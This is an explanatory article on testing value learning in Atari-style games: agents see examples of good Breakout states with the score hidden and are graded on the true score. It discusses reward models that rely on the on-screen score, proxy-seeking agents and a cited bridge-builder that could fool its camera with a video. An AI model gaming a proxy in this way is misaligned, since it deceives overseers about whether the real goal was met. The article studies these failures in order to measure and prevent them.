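# Learning a Game's Goal from Examples of Good States: Atari-Style Games as a Test of Value Learning

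## What does it mean to point an agent at good states?

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer from evidence what people want, instead of being given a written objective. One way to test such a system is to have it play an old video game without seeing the score. The experimenter shows or describes some good moments of the game to the system, then grades its play by the hidden score. No standard benchmark has exactly this form, but several lines of research each test a part of it. Most of them use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

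### Breakout with the score

Atari released Breakout as an arcade game in 1976 and for its Atari 2600 home console in 1978. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks at the top. A brick disappears when the ball hits it, and the player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, the version that researchers use gives the player five lives and four actions (do nothing, fire, move right, move left), and the points for each brick depend on its colour.

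The agent is the program that plays the game. The state is the full situation in the game at one moment. In Breakout, this includes the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the remaining bricks, and the number of lives left. A single screen image shows only part of the state, since a still picture does not show the ball's direction. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which in Breakout is the points it just scored. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward.

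A state's reward is a different thing from its value. The value is the total future reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards, given how it plays. Researchers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, so that distant points count for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₖ is the reward k steps after the state s, and E is the average over the ways the game might go. Suppose the ball has just hit a brick worth seven points, but the paddle is on the far side of the screen and the player is on the last life. The reward is 7 and no more follows, so the value is also 7. Suppose instead the ball is slipping into the space above the wall through a gap at its edge, which good Breakout players aim for. The reward at that moment is zero, but the ball will now bounce around behind the wall without help from the paddle. If it hits a seven-point brick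 every ten steps, ten times over, then with γ = 0.99 the value is about 42.

### Breakout without the score

An agent that has the screen and the joystick but no reward can still learn how a game behaves. It can learn that the ball bounces, bricks vanish and lives run out, but not whether a vanishing brick is good or bad. The same game can support quite different goals. For example, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes training agents to keep exactly level with other cars in the racing game Enduro, where the score goes up when the player passes them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the point formally. It describes a task as an environment without a reward function, plus a user with intentions, and notes that the environment alone does not determine which behaviour is correct. The missing information has to come from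 the user or from assumptions the agent starts with.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem with far more capable systems than game players in mind. In the abstract that appears in *New report* (2015), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares worries that a superintelligent machine will do what its programmers wrote rather than what they meant. Soares asks how to build a system that learns what to value, for instance from labelled training data. The most familiar technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), methods of this kind assume that the person acts effectively to get what they want, which a beginner at Breakout may not do.

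*What is ambitious value learning?* argues for inferring goals instead of copying behaviour because imitation can at best match human performance, while a system that knew what people cared about could exceed it. An agent that copies a mediocre Breakout player will miss the ball where that player missed it, but an agent that has inferred that the player wanted the bricks gone can practise clearing them.

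A pointer is evidence that identifies good states but doesn't specify what makes them good. Alignment researchers also use the word in a wider sense. In *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski asks how to give a system a small amount of information that "points at" human values, so that it then does its best to learn the rest. In both senses, pointing is like teaching the word "chair" by pointing at chairs. The weakness is that the learner has to guess what the examples have in common.

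Demski gives an example of this in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. A system learns to build bridges from examples of successful bridge-building. If it judges success by what its camera shows, it can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. If it judges success by its model of the physical world, the video no longer counts, but the system could still interpret "building a bridge" as "being one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building". That interpretation fits the examples at least as well as the intended one, and more examples can't rule it out, because every new label fits it too.

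Breakout gives a simpler example of this difficulty. Suppose the experimenter shows the agent a screen with the ball above the wall and marks it as good. This example is equally compatible with two interpretations. The experimenter may mean that the state has high value because many bricks are about to break, but the agent may conclude that having the ball above the wall is itself the reward. The agent would then prefer a wall with a few bricks left to trap the ball over no wall.

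### What the experimenter can hand over

Screens are one kind of evidence about a game's goal. Leike and colleagues list others that earlier work had explored, including demonstrations and preferences between stretches of behaviour, alongside examples of goal states. Researchers often combine them. For example, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games from demonstrations and human comparisons, without the games' rewards. The table lists the main kinds of evidence for Breakout.

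| Evidence | In Breakout | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| One goal image | A picture of the screen with the wall gone | Which features of the picture matter (the missing bricks, the paddle's position, the lives left), how good any other state is, and how to get there |
| A set of success examples | Fifty screens from late in good games | What the screens share that makes them good, whether some are better than others, and how to reach any of them |
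| Demonstrations | Recordings of a person playing | Which moves served the goal and which were slips or habits, and how to outdo the player |
| Human comparisons of clips | Pairs of short clips, with a person's choice of the better one | Why that clip was better and by how much, and what to make of situations that appear in no clip |
| A text description | "Knock out the bricks and don't lose the ball" | What on the screen the words refer to, what the sentence omits (some colours earn more points), and how to play |
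| Nothing | The game alone | Everything, including whether there is a goal; the agent can only guess, for instance, that designers put bricks in a game for players to break |

Only the goal image and the success examples are pointers in the strict sense, because they show good states and nothing more. A demonstration also shows how to reach a good state, comparisons rank clips, and a sentence can describe what makes a state good.

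It does not follow that richer evidence is always the better choice, because the kinds differ in what they ask of the person. Leike and colleagues observe that demonstrations require a user who already knows how to do the task nearly as well as possible, and that agents which follow such a user seldom become much better than people. They assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Breakout fits the assumption well: somebody who has never cleared the wall can recognise a cleared one at a glance. (Getting hold of the picture is another matter, since somebody has to reach the state first, or fake it.)

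### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of the experiments use ALE, a free program introduced by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. It wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600 so that an agent can play in place of a person. The console is tiny by modern standards, with a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, 128 colours and 128 bytes of working memory. Its joystick has nine positions and one button, which makes 18 possible actions. Companies released over 500 original games for the console. The 2014 version of ALE supported 61 of them, according to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), and ALE now supports more than 100, according to Hugging Face's *Atari Environment* page.

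ALE reads each game's running score and normally gives the agent the change in score from one frame to the next as its reward. An experimenter can withhold that number from the agent and still record it. ALE can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later, so the experimenter can collect exact states as examples and start the agent from any of them.

The agent can receive the screen or the 128 bytes of memory. *OCAtari* (2023) adds a third form of state description, a list of the objects in the game, and cites work suggesting that agents need such lists before they can use a language model together with, say, the game's instruction manual. The choice of form can affect how well an agent learns. Bellemare and colleagues gave one learning agent the raw memory, which holds nearly all the information about the game, and it did no better than agents that saw only the screen. In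 the shooting game Zaxxon it averaged 304 points, against 3,365 for the best of the screen-based agents. They explain that the image carries structure that is hard to extract from the bits. The form should also matter when we use examples to point an agent at good states. Fifty memory dumps and fifty screenshots of the same good moments may single out the same states, but an agent may still learn much more from one set than from the other.

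Researchers like these games for reasons unrelated to value learning. The games are varied, and other people made them, so an experimenter cannot tailor them to a favourite method. *Atari-5* adds that designers made the games for people, which guarantees that a person can learn to play them, and that human scores give a standard for good play.

Atari-style games are attractive for testing value learning because they have a score. Human values have no equivalent. If a system infers what somebody cares about, nobody can look up the right answer, and that person may be unable to state it. Leike and colleagues make the same contrast between Atari games and tasks such as running a business, where the objective exists only in the user's intentions. With a game, the experimenter can hide the score, let the agent infer what it can, and then use the score to grade the result exactly. P., in *All of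 P.'s Comments + Replies*, proposed a benchmark along these lines on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, with recordings of human players as the evidence.

The game score is an imperfect answer key. *A Comparison of learning algorithms* states that in most of the games the score can serve as a reward "without issue", but Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best of their policies was to do nothing. An agent that in effect doesn't play never loses a point. So the score is the right answer by stipulation, and the policy that scores best may not be what anyone would call playing well. In a discussion under Armstrong (2020), *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, Charlie Steiner called it "a little dull" for a score to represent human value and preferred games with aesthetic choices. A score also covers only what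 happens inside the game, while people care about many things that a screen doesn't show.

### Inferring the goal, reaching it and acting on it

A game's final score combines abilities that should be considered separately. Leike and colleagues distinguish learning what to achieve (the "What?") from learning how to achieve it (the "How?"). In Breakout, the "What?" is learning that the bricks should be removed, and the "How?" is learning to get the paddle under the ball in time. An agent that understands the goal perfectly but keeps missing the ball will score about as badly as one that has mistakenly learned that the goal is to keep the paddle in the left-hand corner.

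Experiments by Bellemare and colleagues show that a score can depend heavily on the "How?" alone. They tested planning programs that had the true reward and could look ahead using the emulator itself, so the programs had no goal to infer. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and must pick up swimmers and surface before the air runs out. A program that examined every sequence of moves could see only about a third of a second ahead and scored 288, while one that concentrated on the more promising branches scored 5,132. Neither program did best in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Venture or Freeway, where rewards are rare and require long plans. If an agent that isn't given the score does badly in one of those games, that is weak evidence that it misread the goal.

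Other games are much easier. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, reports that the deep network that Mnih and colleagues trained in 2015, with the score as reward, beat the human standard in 29 of 49 Atari games. In those games, an existing method can handle the "How?", so if an agent fails without the score, it more likely failed to infer the goal.

Acting on the goal is a further ability, which is easy to overlook because many designs build it in. When an agent infers a reward function and then trains to maximise it, the inferred goal drives the behaviour, if imperfectly, and a researcher can examine the goal and the behaviour separately. A language model has no such built-in link. It may correctly write that the player should clear the bricks, and then choose moves that have little to do with what it wrote.

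A high score should be interpreted as carefully as a low one. In Breakout, an agent that has learned only that losing the ball is bad will keep the ball in play, and a ball in play breaks bricks. It could score very well for most of a game without inferring that the bricks matter.

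## How is the test built so that it measures inference of the goal?

To test whether an agent has inferred the goal, the experimenter has to choose a suitable game, hide every trace of its score, prepare the pointers, let the agent act without reward, and then grade its play on the true reward. Careless design at any step can let an agent score well without understanding the goal, or make it score poorly despite understanding it.

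### A proposed benchmark and the data that already exist

P. set out rules for such a test in comments under a 2022 advert from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, for jobs evaluating AI models. In the simplest version, people try to score as many points as they can in a game that is new to them. The experimenter records what they see and which controls they use. The agent gets the recordings without the scores, then plays the game itself, again without reward and preferably with the score off the screen. The experimenter grades the agent on the true reward.

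P. wanted players so clumsy that an agent which imitated them would do very badly. An agent that copied recordings of an expert could score like an expert without understanding anything. If the recordings show a beginner who keeps reaching the ball too late, the agent has to do something other than copy to score well. P. also hoped to measure Goodharting, which happens when a system optimises an imperfect stand-in for a goal so hard that the goal suffers. In a game, the experimenter could see this directly as a loss of points.

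The proposal uses demonstrations, but it is easy to adapt to examples of good states. The experimenter can pick good moments from the beginners' games and give the agent only those screens. This also keeps the agent from copying the players' joystick movements, because a still screen doesn't show them.

A harder version has two players. The experimenter first trains a program to imitate a human player as closely as possible. The agent then joins the imitator as the second player, with its own view of the action and no recordings, and has to maximise the human's reward. This is closer to how an AI assistant would learn what somebody wants, and P. had not seen it in any paper.

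Lawrence Chan replied to P. that the field had plenty of tests and only lacked an agreed standard. He claimed that every paper on inverse reinforcement learning in video games already follows the simple protocol, at least with trained agents as the demonstrators. One of his four examples, *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018), inferred a reward from demonstrations and used it to play the simple game Catcher well and score some points in Enduro. P. had already granted that researchers do something similar, but objected that their agents learn from other programs and that the details vary from paper to paper. The objection about demonstrators matters because a program trained on the score pursues it far more consistently than a beginner does, so its behaviour is easier to interpret.

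Chan pointed to two public datasets of human play, Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded 117 hours of play by four amateurs across 20 games, along with their eye movements and the reward at every frame. The game paused at each frame until the player pressed a key. At normal speed, people take about a quarter of a second to react, which in one Breakout example was long enough to lose the ball. The delay also meant that the recording paired the player's move with a screen 17 frames later than the one that prompted it. With the pauses, the players averaged 440 points in 15 minutes of Breakout, compared with about 31 in two earlier studies at full speed. In eight games they roughly matched or beat the world record.

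These recordings meet neither requirement of P.'s test, since the players already knew the games and played them extremely well. A perfect imitator would come close to a record score without inferring anything. Zhang and colleagues mention an older collection, the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, which gathered games online from players of varied skill. The games of its weakest players may suit the test better.

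Farama Foundation's *The CrowdPlay Atari Dataset* describes over 300 hours of play, including games between two people and games between a person and an AI. The paper behind it, *CrowdPlay*, presents the data as a resource for imitation learning and for learning from fixed recordings. This dataset has a different problem, which is that the organisers asked people to behave in a particular way in some games. An example in Farama Foundation's *Using the CrowdPlay Dataset Engine* selects Space Invaders games in which the players had a task labelled "insideout". A player following such an instruction isn't simply trying to score, so the score would be the wrong answer key. The ordinary games avoid this problem, and the two-player games could help with the harder version of the proposal.

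Most of the parts exist, as Chan said, but P. was right that nobody had assembled them. Chan guessed that researchers had lost interest in demonstrations and moved on to comparisons, language feedback and language models. Beth Barnes, who ran ARC's evaluations project, called the benchmark reasonable but gave it low priority, because she didn't expect learning human values to be the obstacle for advanced AI.

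### Choosing a game and hiding its score

An existing algorithm should be able to learn a suitable game when given the true reward. The game's score should also reward playing, which rules out Tennis, where the best policy Bellemare and colleagues found was to do nothing. Breakout meets both conditions, but it needs an extra control for agents that only try to survive.

An agent that isn't given the reward may still be able to see the score on the screen. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) showed how much this can matter in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained neural networks to predict the reward in Breakout and Seaquest from the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The reward was 1 when the player had just scored and 0 otherwise. Because the networks learned from the true rewards in games played by an expert agent, the experiment tests what a reward model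 learns to depend on when the evidence is about as good as it could be, not whether a system can infer a goal from pointers.

The researchers blurred one small region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. A large change means the network relied on something in that region, such as an object's exact position or its movement between frames. Repeating this across the screen produces a heat map. The prediction depended most on the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest.

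The difference arises because Seaquest updates its score display in the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help the network. The Seaquest network only has to notice that the digits have changed and doesn't need to read them. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's became much noisier. They recommend removing the display from any Atari test of reward learning, because no such simple cue reveals the reward in real life.

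Breakout's one-step delay would not stop an agent from using the score in a test based on example screens, because each screen shows the running total and the delay barely changes a total of 300. If the fifty good screens all come from late in good games, their simplest common feature may be a large number at the top. An agent that learned to increase that number would then be pursuing exactly the true reward, and could score very well without learning that bricks matter.

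The score can also reach the agent by routes other than the picture. As Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) explain in *TOYBOX*, ALE reads the score from the console's memory, so an agent that receives the full memory also receives the score. Object lists can include it too, although *OCAtari* has a switch that filters out the score and the lives counter. The experimenter has to apply the same mask to the pointers and the live game. If the digits appear in only one of them, the agent will have to apply what it learned to screens that look different, as the Seaquest network did.

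Information about the goal can also leak in two ways that don't involve the display. First, an agent that notices when the game ends can learn to avoid whatever ends it, which in Breakout is most of what it takes to score well. The experimenter can hide the ending by starting a new game without any signal, or leave it in and report it. Second, an experimenter who tries twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest true score has used the hidden score to select the goal. It would be safer to make such choices on other games first.

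### Preparing the pointers

The experimenter needs a rule for what counts as a good state. In Breakout, the rule could pick screens where a brick has just broken (reward), screens with the ball above the wall (value), or screens with few bricks left (progress already made). An agent might reasonably draw a different conclusion from each set, so the experimenter should fix the rule in advance and report both the rule and what the agent was told about it.

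Irrelevant details should vary across the examples. If all fifty screens come from the same playthrough, they may all show three lives and a paddle on the left, and an agent could reasonably treat those features as the goal. Examples from many playthroughs and many players make such coincidences less likely. Including ordinary screens without a "good" label also helps, although this gives the agent more than pointers in the strict sense.

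The form of the examples matters too. An agent that gets screenshots has to find the ball before it can infer anything about it. An object list removes this step. In *OCAtari*, each entry gives an object's category, position, size and colour, and sometimes another property, such as the direction a skier is facing or the level of an oxygen bar.

The software produces these lists in two ways. One searches the screen for known colours in expected places and covers 46 games. The other reads the console's memory, covers 44 games, and is about 50 times faster on average. To work out what the memory contained, the developers let agents play while the screen-based method tracked the objects, then looked for bytes that changed along with them. They also altered individual bytes and watched how the picture changed.

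The two methods agree closely. Measured against the screen-based lists, the memory-based lists had an average F1 score of 94% across seven games, where F1 accounts for both missed and spurious objects. Two neural networks that had to discover the objects themselves scored 77% and 31%. Finding the objects is therefore hard for some systems, so an agent could do badly on a test with screenshots alone because of poor vision rather than poor inference. The experimenter can check by giving the agent the same fifty states once as screenshots and once as lists. If it does much better with the lists, it probably had trouble interpreting the screenshots.

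Object lists often contain enough information to play well. *OCAtari* reports that agents trained only on object positions did at least as well as agents trained on pixels in eight games. But a list can contain different information from a screenshot of the same moment. The lists leave out the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man, and the memory-based version includes objects that have blinked off the screen. Names can also reveal part of the answer, because a language model that sees an object labeled "enemy" learns something that the pixels don't show.

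### Letting the agent play, and separating inference from skill

The agent now practises without reward. The experimenter should limit its practice time, then test it on new games with its learning switched off. The experimenter should grade it by the full game score, even if training uses something simpler. Foley and colleagues note that typical set-ups reduce each reward to +1, 0 or −1, which in Breakout makes a one-point brick worth as much as a seven-point brick.

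To tell whether a low grade reflects poor inference or poor play, the experimenter can train a second agent with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice, but on the true reward. A third agent that moves at random provides the baseline. The inference ratio is then:

inference ratio = (score with inferred reward − random score) / (score with true reward − random score)

Suppose that in Breakout, random play scores 2, the agent with the true reward scores 402, and the agent with the inferred reward scores 202. The ratio is (202 − 2) / (402 − 2) = 0.5, so the agent with the inferred reward got half the improvement over random play that the same algorithm achieved with the true reward. If the agent with the true reward had scored only 210, the same 202 would give a ratio of 0.96, and the low score would mostly reflect a weak algorithm.

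Michaud and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind, but they fitted their reward models to true rewards instead of inferring them from pointers. They trained all the reward models with the score on the screen, and trained each agent for 10 million steps. The last column below is the ratio of the two scores. Subtracting a random baseline from the scores first would lower the ratios slightly.

| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Learned ÷ true |
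|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 0.58 |

Even with near-ideal evidence, the agent with the learned reward scored less than half as much as the agent with the true reward in three of the four cases, so a ratio of 0.4 from a handful of example screens would be impressive. The Seaquest results show why the ratio should be read alongside the raw scores. Removing the display made the reward model's predictions worse, but the ratio rose from 0.41 to 0.58 because the agent with the true reward lost a larger share of its score. The results have no error ranges, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

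The ratio has other weaknesses. If the agent with the true reward barely beats random play, as many would in Montezuma's Revenge, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. The ratio can also exceed 1, because an inferred reward that gives credit for progress towards a point may be easier to learn from than the points themselves. In Breakout, an agent may earn a high ratio just by surviving. Adding a fourth agent, trained only to avoid losing lives, addresses this problem. If it scores 182 in the invented example, its ratio is 0.45, so the other agent's earlier 0.5 is very weak evidence that it learned anything about bricks.

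Some agents, such as a language model that reads the screen and picks a move, never train on a reward. For these, the closest equivalent of the second agent is the same model given the scoring rules in writing.

### Checking the inferred reward directly

When an agent produces an inferred reward, the experimenter can compare it with the true reward on held-out states, which were not used in the inference. This comparison doesn't depend on playing skill. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, examined both their reward model's fit and their agents' scores.

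A small experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows that a good prediction score can miss errors in a learned reward. An agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. It earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. A network fitted to this reward predicted it accurately in normal play. The researchers then tested the network on screens that could not normally occur. With no goal block on the grid, its output was close to 1. With two blocks, one of them covered by the agent, it was close to 0. With many blocks, it was negative.

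The network had learned to reward the absence of a visible goal block. In normal play this is the same as reaching the goal, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Agents trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, even on a grid with two blocks, so the inference ratio would have been close to 1. But if the grid had contained an object that destroyed all the goal blocks, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to that object and earned a true reward of 0.

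Comparing reward functions directly can also flag differences that don't affect which policy is best. Doubling every reward is one example. For another, suppose an inferred reward for Breakout matches the true one, except that it adds 10 points when the ball gets above the wall and subtracts 10 when it comes back down. Ignoring discounting, each trip adds nothing overall, so the best policy stays the same even though the inferred and true rewards disagree whenever the ball crosses the wall. But a tiny error that swaps the best state with the second best can change the policy a great deal. Michaud and colleagues point to a measure called EPIC, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences like the first two.

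The held-out states should come from random play, mediocre play, and the agent trained on the inferred reward, as well as expert play. An agent in training will spend much of its time in states that no expert visits. Training will also push it toward the states where the inferred reward is highest, including any where that reward is too high by mistake.

The experimenter can also build specific states. Foley and colleagues rewrote Atari games so that a researcher can export the state of a game, change it, and restart the game from there. They used this to test two Breakout agents that had trained on the true reward and averaged 407 and 777 points. They tried different launch angles for the ball, a wall with a single brick left, and a wall with a tunnel that needed one more brick removed, running 30 trials of each set-up. The agents handled most launch angles but were erratic at hitting the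 last brick. They also didn't aim for the unfinished tunnel. One tended to send the ball to the right of the screen and the other to the centre, wherever the tunnel was. These tests measure skill rather than inference of the goal, because the agents had trained on the score.

The same editing can test an inferred reward. For example, an agent might see the ball above the wall and conclude that this position is the goal. To check for this mistake, the experimenter can make two copies of a state in which every brick of the final wall is gone, one with the ball at the top and one with it in the middle. No points remain, so the ball's position should make no difference. If the inferred reward is consistently higher for the first copy, the agent has probably mistaken a means of scoring for the goal. One pair is weak evidence because a network may respond oddly to any unfamiliar screen, so the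 experimenter would need many pairs, including some that occur in ordinary play.

Toybox's games look almost identical to the originals but do not reproduce every quirk of the console, so the pointers, the practice and the tests should all come from the same version. An experimenter who needs the original games can use *OCAtari* to change the games' memory directly. Foley and colleagues considered such tests impractical in ALE because someone would first have to work out what the memory contained. OCAtari's developers have since done much of that work for more than 40 games.

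## How much can a set of good states settle in principle?

An agent may fail this kind of test because the examples don't contain enough information to identify the goal. To work out how much the examples can settle, we can set aside perception and playing skill and imagine an ideal reasoner that knows every state of the game and draws exactly the conclusions the evidence supports.

### Three examples and three hypotheses

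Take a miniature Breakout with 100 states. Some subset G of them is good, and only the experimenter knows which. The reasoner sees n examples from G and has to work out the rest. A hypothesis h is a candidate for G, so it is itself a set of states. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis once the examples x₁ to xₙ are in:

P(h | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(x₁, …, xₙ | h) × P(h)

The prior, P(h), is how plausible the hypothesis was before we saw the examples. The other factor, the likelihood, is how probable these examples would be if h were true. The sign ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1.

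Suppose the reasoner considers three hypotheses and starts with a probability of one third for each:

- The good states are those with no bricks left (4 states).
- They are those with at most two bricks left (20 states).
- They are those with at least half the wall gone (50 states).

These sets are nested, so a screen with no bricks fits all three. The experimenter shows three such screens.

The reasoner's conclusion should depend on how the experimenter picked the examples. Suppose the experimenter drew each of the three at random from the good states. If the goal is "no bricks left", there are 4 good states, so each draw had a 1/4 chance of producing the screen it did, and the likelihood of all three is (1/4)³ = 1/64. The likelihood is 1/8,000 for "at most two bricks left", which has 20 good states, and 1/125,000 for "at least half the wall gone", which has 50. If the three goals were equally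 probable beforehand, their probabilities are now about 99.2%, 0.8% and 0.05%. "No bricks left" is far more probable because three random draws from 20 or 50 good states would be unlikely to all land among the four with no bricks.

Now suppose the experimenter chose three screens without regard to G, say because they came last in a recording, and only then checked that each was good. The chance of choosing those screens is the same whatever G is, and the screens would pass the check under all three hypotheses, so the likelihoods are equal and the probability of each hypothesis stays at one third. Examples chosen this way can only rule out hypotheses that exclude them.

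Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, based a theory of how people generalise on this difference. Researchers call the two cases strong and weak sampling. They call the preference for the smallest set that fits the size principle, and it holds only under strong sampling. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people didn't follow the principle consistently even when the random sampling was explicit, though they followed it more often than when sampling was weak or unspecified.

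The examples in a real test would probably fit neither case. An experimenter who takes fifty screens from the ends of good games samples the good states unevenly. If states with one or two bricks left are also good, a reasoner that assumes even sampling will become nearly certain of the wrong hypothesis, "no bricks left", and more final screens will make it more certain. A single example with one brick left would correct the error by ruling out that hypothesis. So borderline examples are more useful than further perfect ones, and the agent needs to know how the experimenter picked the examples.

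### Rivals that pick out the same states

A fourth hypothesis is that the good states are those in which the score display shows the maximum. In the miniature game the display reaches its maximum exactly when the last brick breaks, so this set contains the same 4 states as "no bricks left". The two hypotheses therefore have the same likelihood, however many examples there are and however the experimenter picked them. With equal priors and random draws, each has a probability of just under 50% after three examples and 50% after three thousand. Only the prior can favour one over the other. This ambiguity is realistic, since the reward model for Seaquest described earlier relied on the score display.

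In the ordinary game, the confusion doesn't lower the agent's score. The agent can achieve one goal without the other only if something besides ordinary play can change the display, such as a glitch that fills it with nines.

A short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows why more data from the same source cannot help at that point. Two worlds can generate exactly the same evidence but have different best actions. For example, people might want the bricks gone in one world and a high number on the display in the other. Any procedure that works from the evidence alone, however many samples it has, will choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time.

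The proof assumes that no other evidence is available. A reliable statement from the person could distinguish the worlds, and so could an intervention. In Breakout, the experimenter could rule out the display hypothesis with one example, by blanking the display on a screen with no bricks and still labeling the screen good.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove something similar for two-player games in which a leader tries to infer what a follower wants from how the follower responds. In some games, a leader that always uses the same strategy cannot guarantee a good result with probability above one half, however long it watches. If it varies its strategy to draw out informative responses, its expected shortfall after K rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. Their motivating example is a ranger patrol that has to anticipate poachers and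 learns little about how they would respond to other routes if it never changes its own.

### Questions that the full list would not answer

Even a reasoner that has identified G exactly still doesn't know how good each state is compared with the others. Suppose one good state is worth 1 and another is worth 10. A safe shot is certain to reach the one worth 1, while a risky shot reaches the one worth 10 half the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The risky shot is better, with an average of 5 against 1. If both states were worth 1, the set of good states would be the same, but the safe shot would be better.

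The list also gives no guidance when the agent can't reach any state on it. If only a cleared wall counts as good, an agent that can't clear the wall has no reason to prefer leaving one brick to leaving forty, although their hidden scores clearly differ. A reasoner that is still slightly unsure which states are good does better. After the three random examples, it gives a state with one brick left a 0.84% chance of being good and a state with half the wall gone a 0.05% chance, so if it can't clear the wall, it will at least aim to leave only one brick. But that ordering comes from the hypotheses it happened to start with, since all three examples showed an empty wall.

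Some goals depend on the order of events, so a set of states can't express them. Suppose the player must fetch a key and then go to a door. If the state description doesn't record whether the player has the key, a screen showing the player at the door counts as a success only if the player fetched the key first.

A reward machine can represent a goal that depends on earlier events. It is a small diagram of stages that tracks progress through the task. If the player must get a key before reaching a door, the machine needs two stages, "no key yet" and "has the key". Touching the key moves the machine from the first stage to the second. Reaching the door gives a reward of 0 in the first stage and 1 in the second. Once we add the current stage to each state's description, the goal becomes a set of states again, so the difficulty is discovering the stages.

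Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, show how to infer a reward machine, which tracks the stages of a task, from behaviour without seeing any rewards or stages. If an expert in the same position acts differently after two different histories, those histories must have ended in different stages. Their program collects such pairs and searches for a machine consistent with all of them. They prove that the histories need be no longer than the number of states times the square of the maximum number of stages, which is 400 steps for 100 states and two stages. Several machines can make the same behaviour optimal, so the program can at best find one of these, which may not be the true one. They tested the method only on small grids. It also needs the expert's actions and the history before each one, which a set of still screens doesn't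 contain.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An agent doesn't need the exact reward function to play well. The previous section gave an example, a 10-point bonus that the agent gets when the ball rises above the wall and loses when it comes down. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. Then change the reward R for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

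R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the Breakout example, Φ is 10 when the ball is above the wall and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent gains 9.9 when the ball goes up, loses 0.1 for every further step that it stays there, and loses 10 when it comes down. With discounting, these amounts cancel exactly. In general, the added terms over a game that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are

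[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests thinking of Φ as a credit attached to each state, which every policy starting there loses in full.

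The potential has to be zero wherever the game can end, or an agent could gain by ending the game with the ball above the wall. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps around a loop can still carry a positive bonus. The cancellation guarantees only that no policy gains overall by going around the loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling, any change that doesn't have this form can make a bad policy optimal in some game. One such change is a bonus of 1 point for every step the ball spends above the wall. With γ = 0.99, keeping the ball there forever would be worth 100 points, so the agent might avoid breaking the bricks that trap it. The agent discussed earlier, which sees the ball above the wall and takes that position to be the goal, will play as before if later penalties fully cancel the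 reward for getting there, after discounting. If it instead counts every step the ball stays there as a gain, its play may be ruined. The example screen is compatible with both rewards.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalised this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat each kind of evidence as a function that maps a reward function to data. If two reward functions produce the same data, nobody can tell them apart from that data, so the question is whether the difference matters for the task. The table gives four of their results for unlimited data.

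| Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The complete policy of a perfect player | Everything except which moves are best in each state |
| The complete policy of a player who errs at random, and less often when an error costs more | Potential-based changes, and how a move's average reward divides among its chance outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Always the scale of the rewards; in some games, also how much larger one reward is than another |
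| The same comparisons with random errors, which are rarer when the difference is larger | Only the rewards for events that can't happen |

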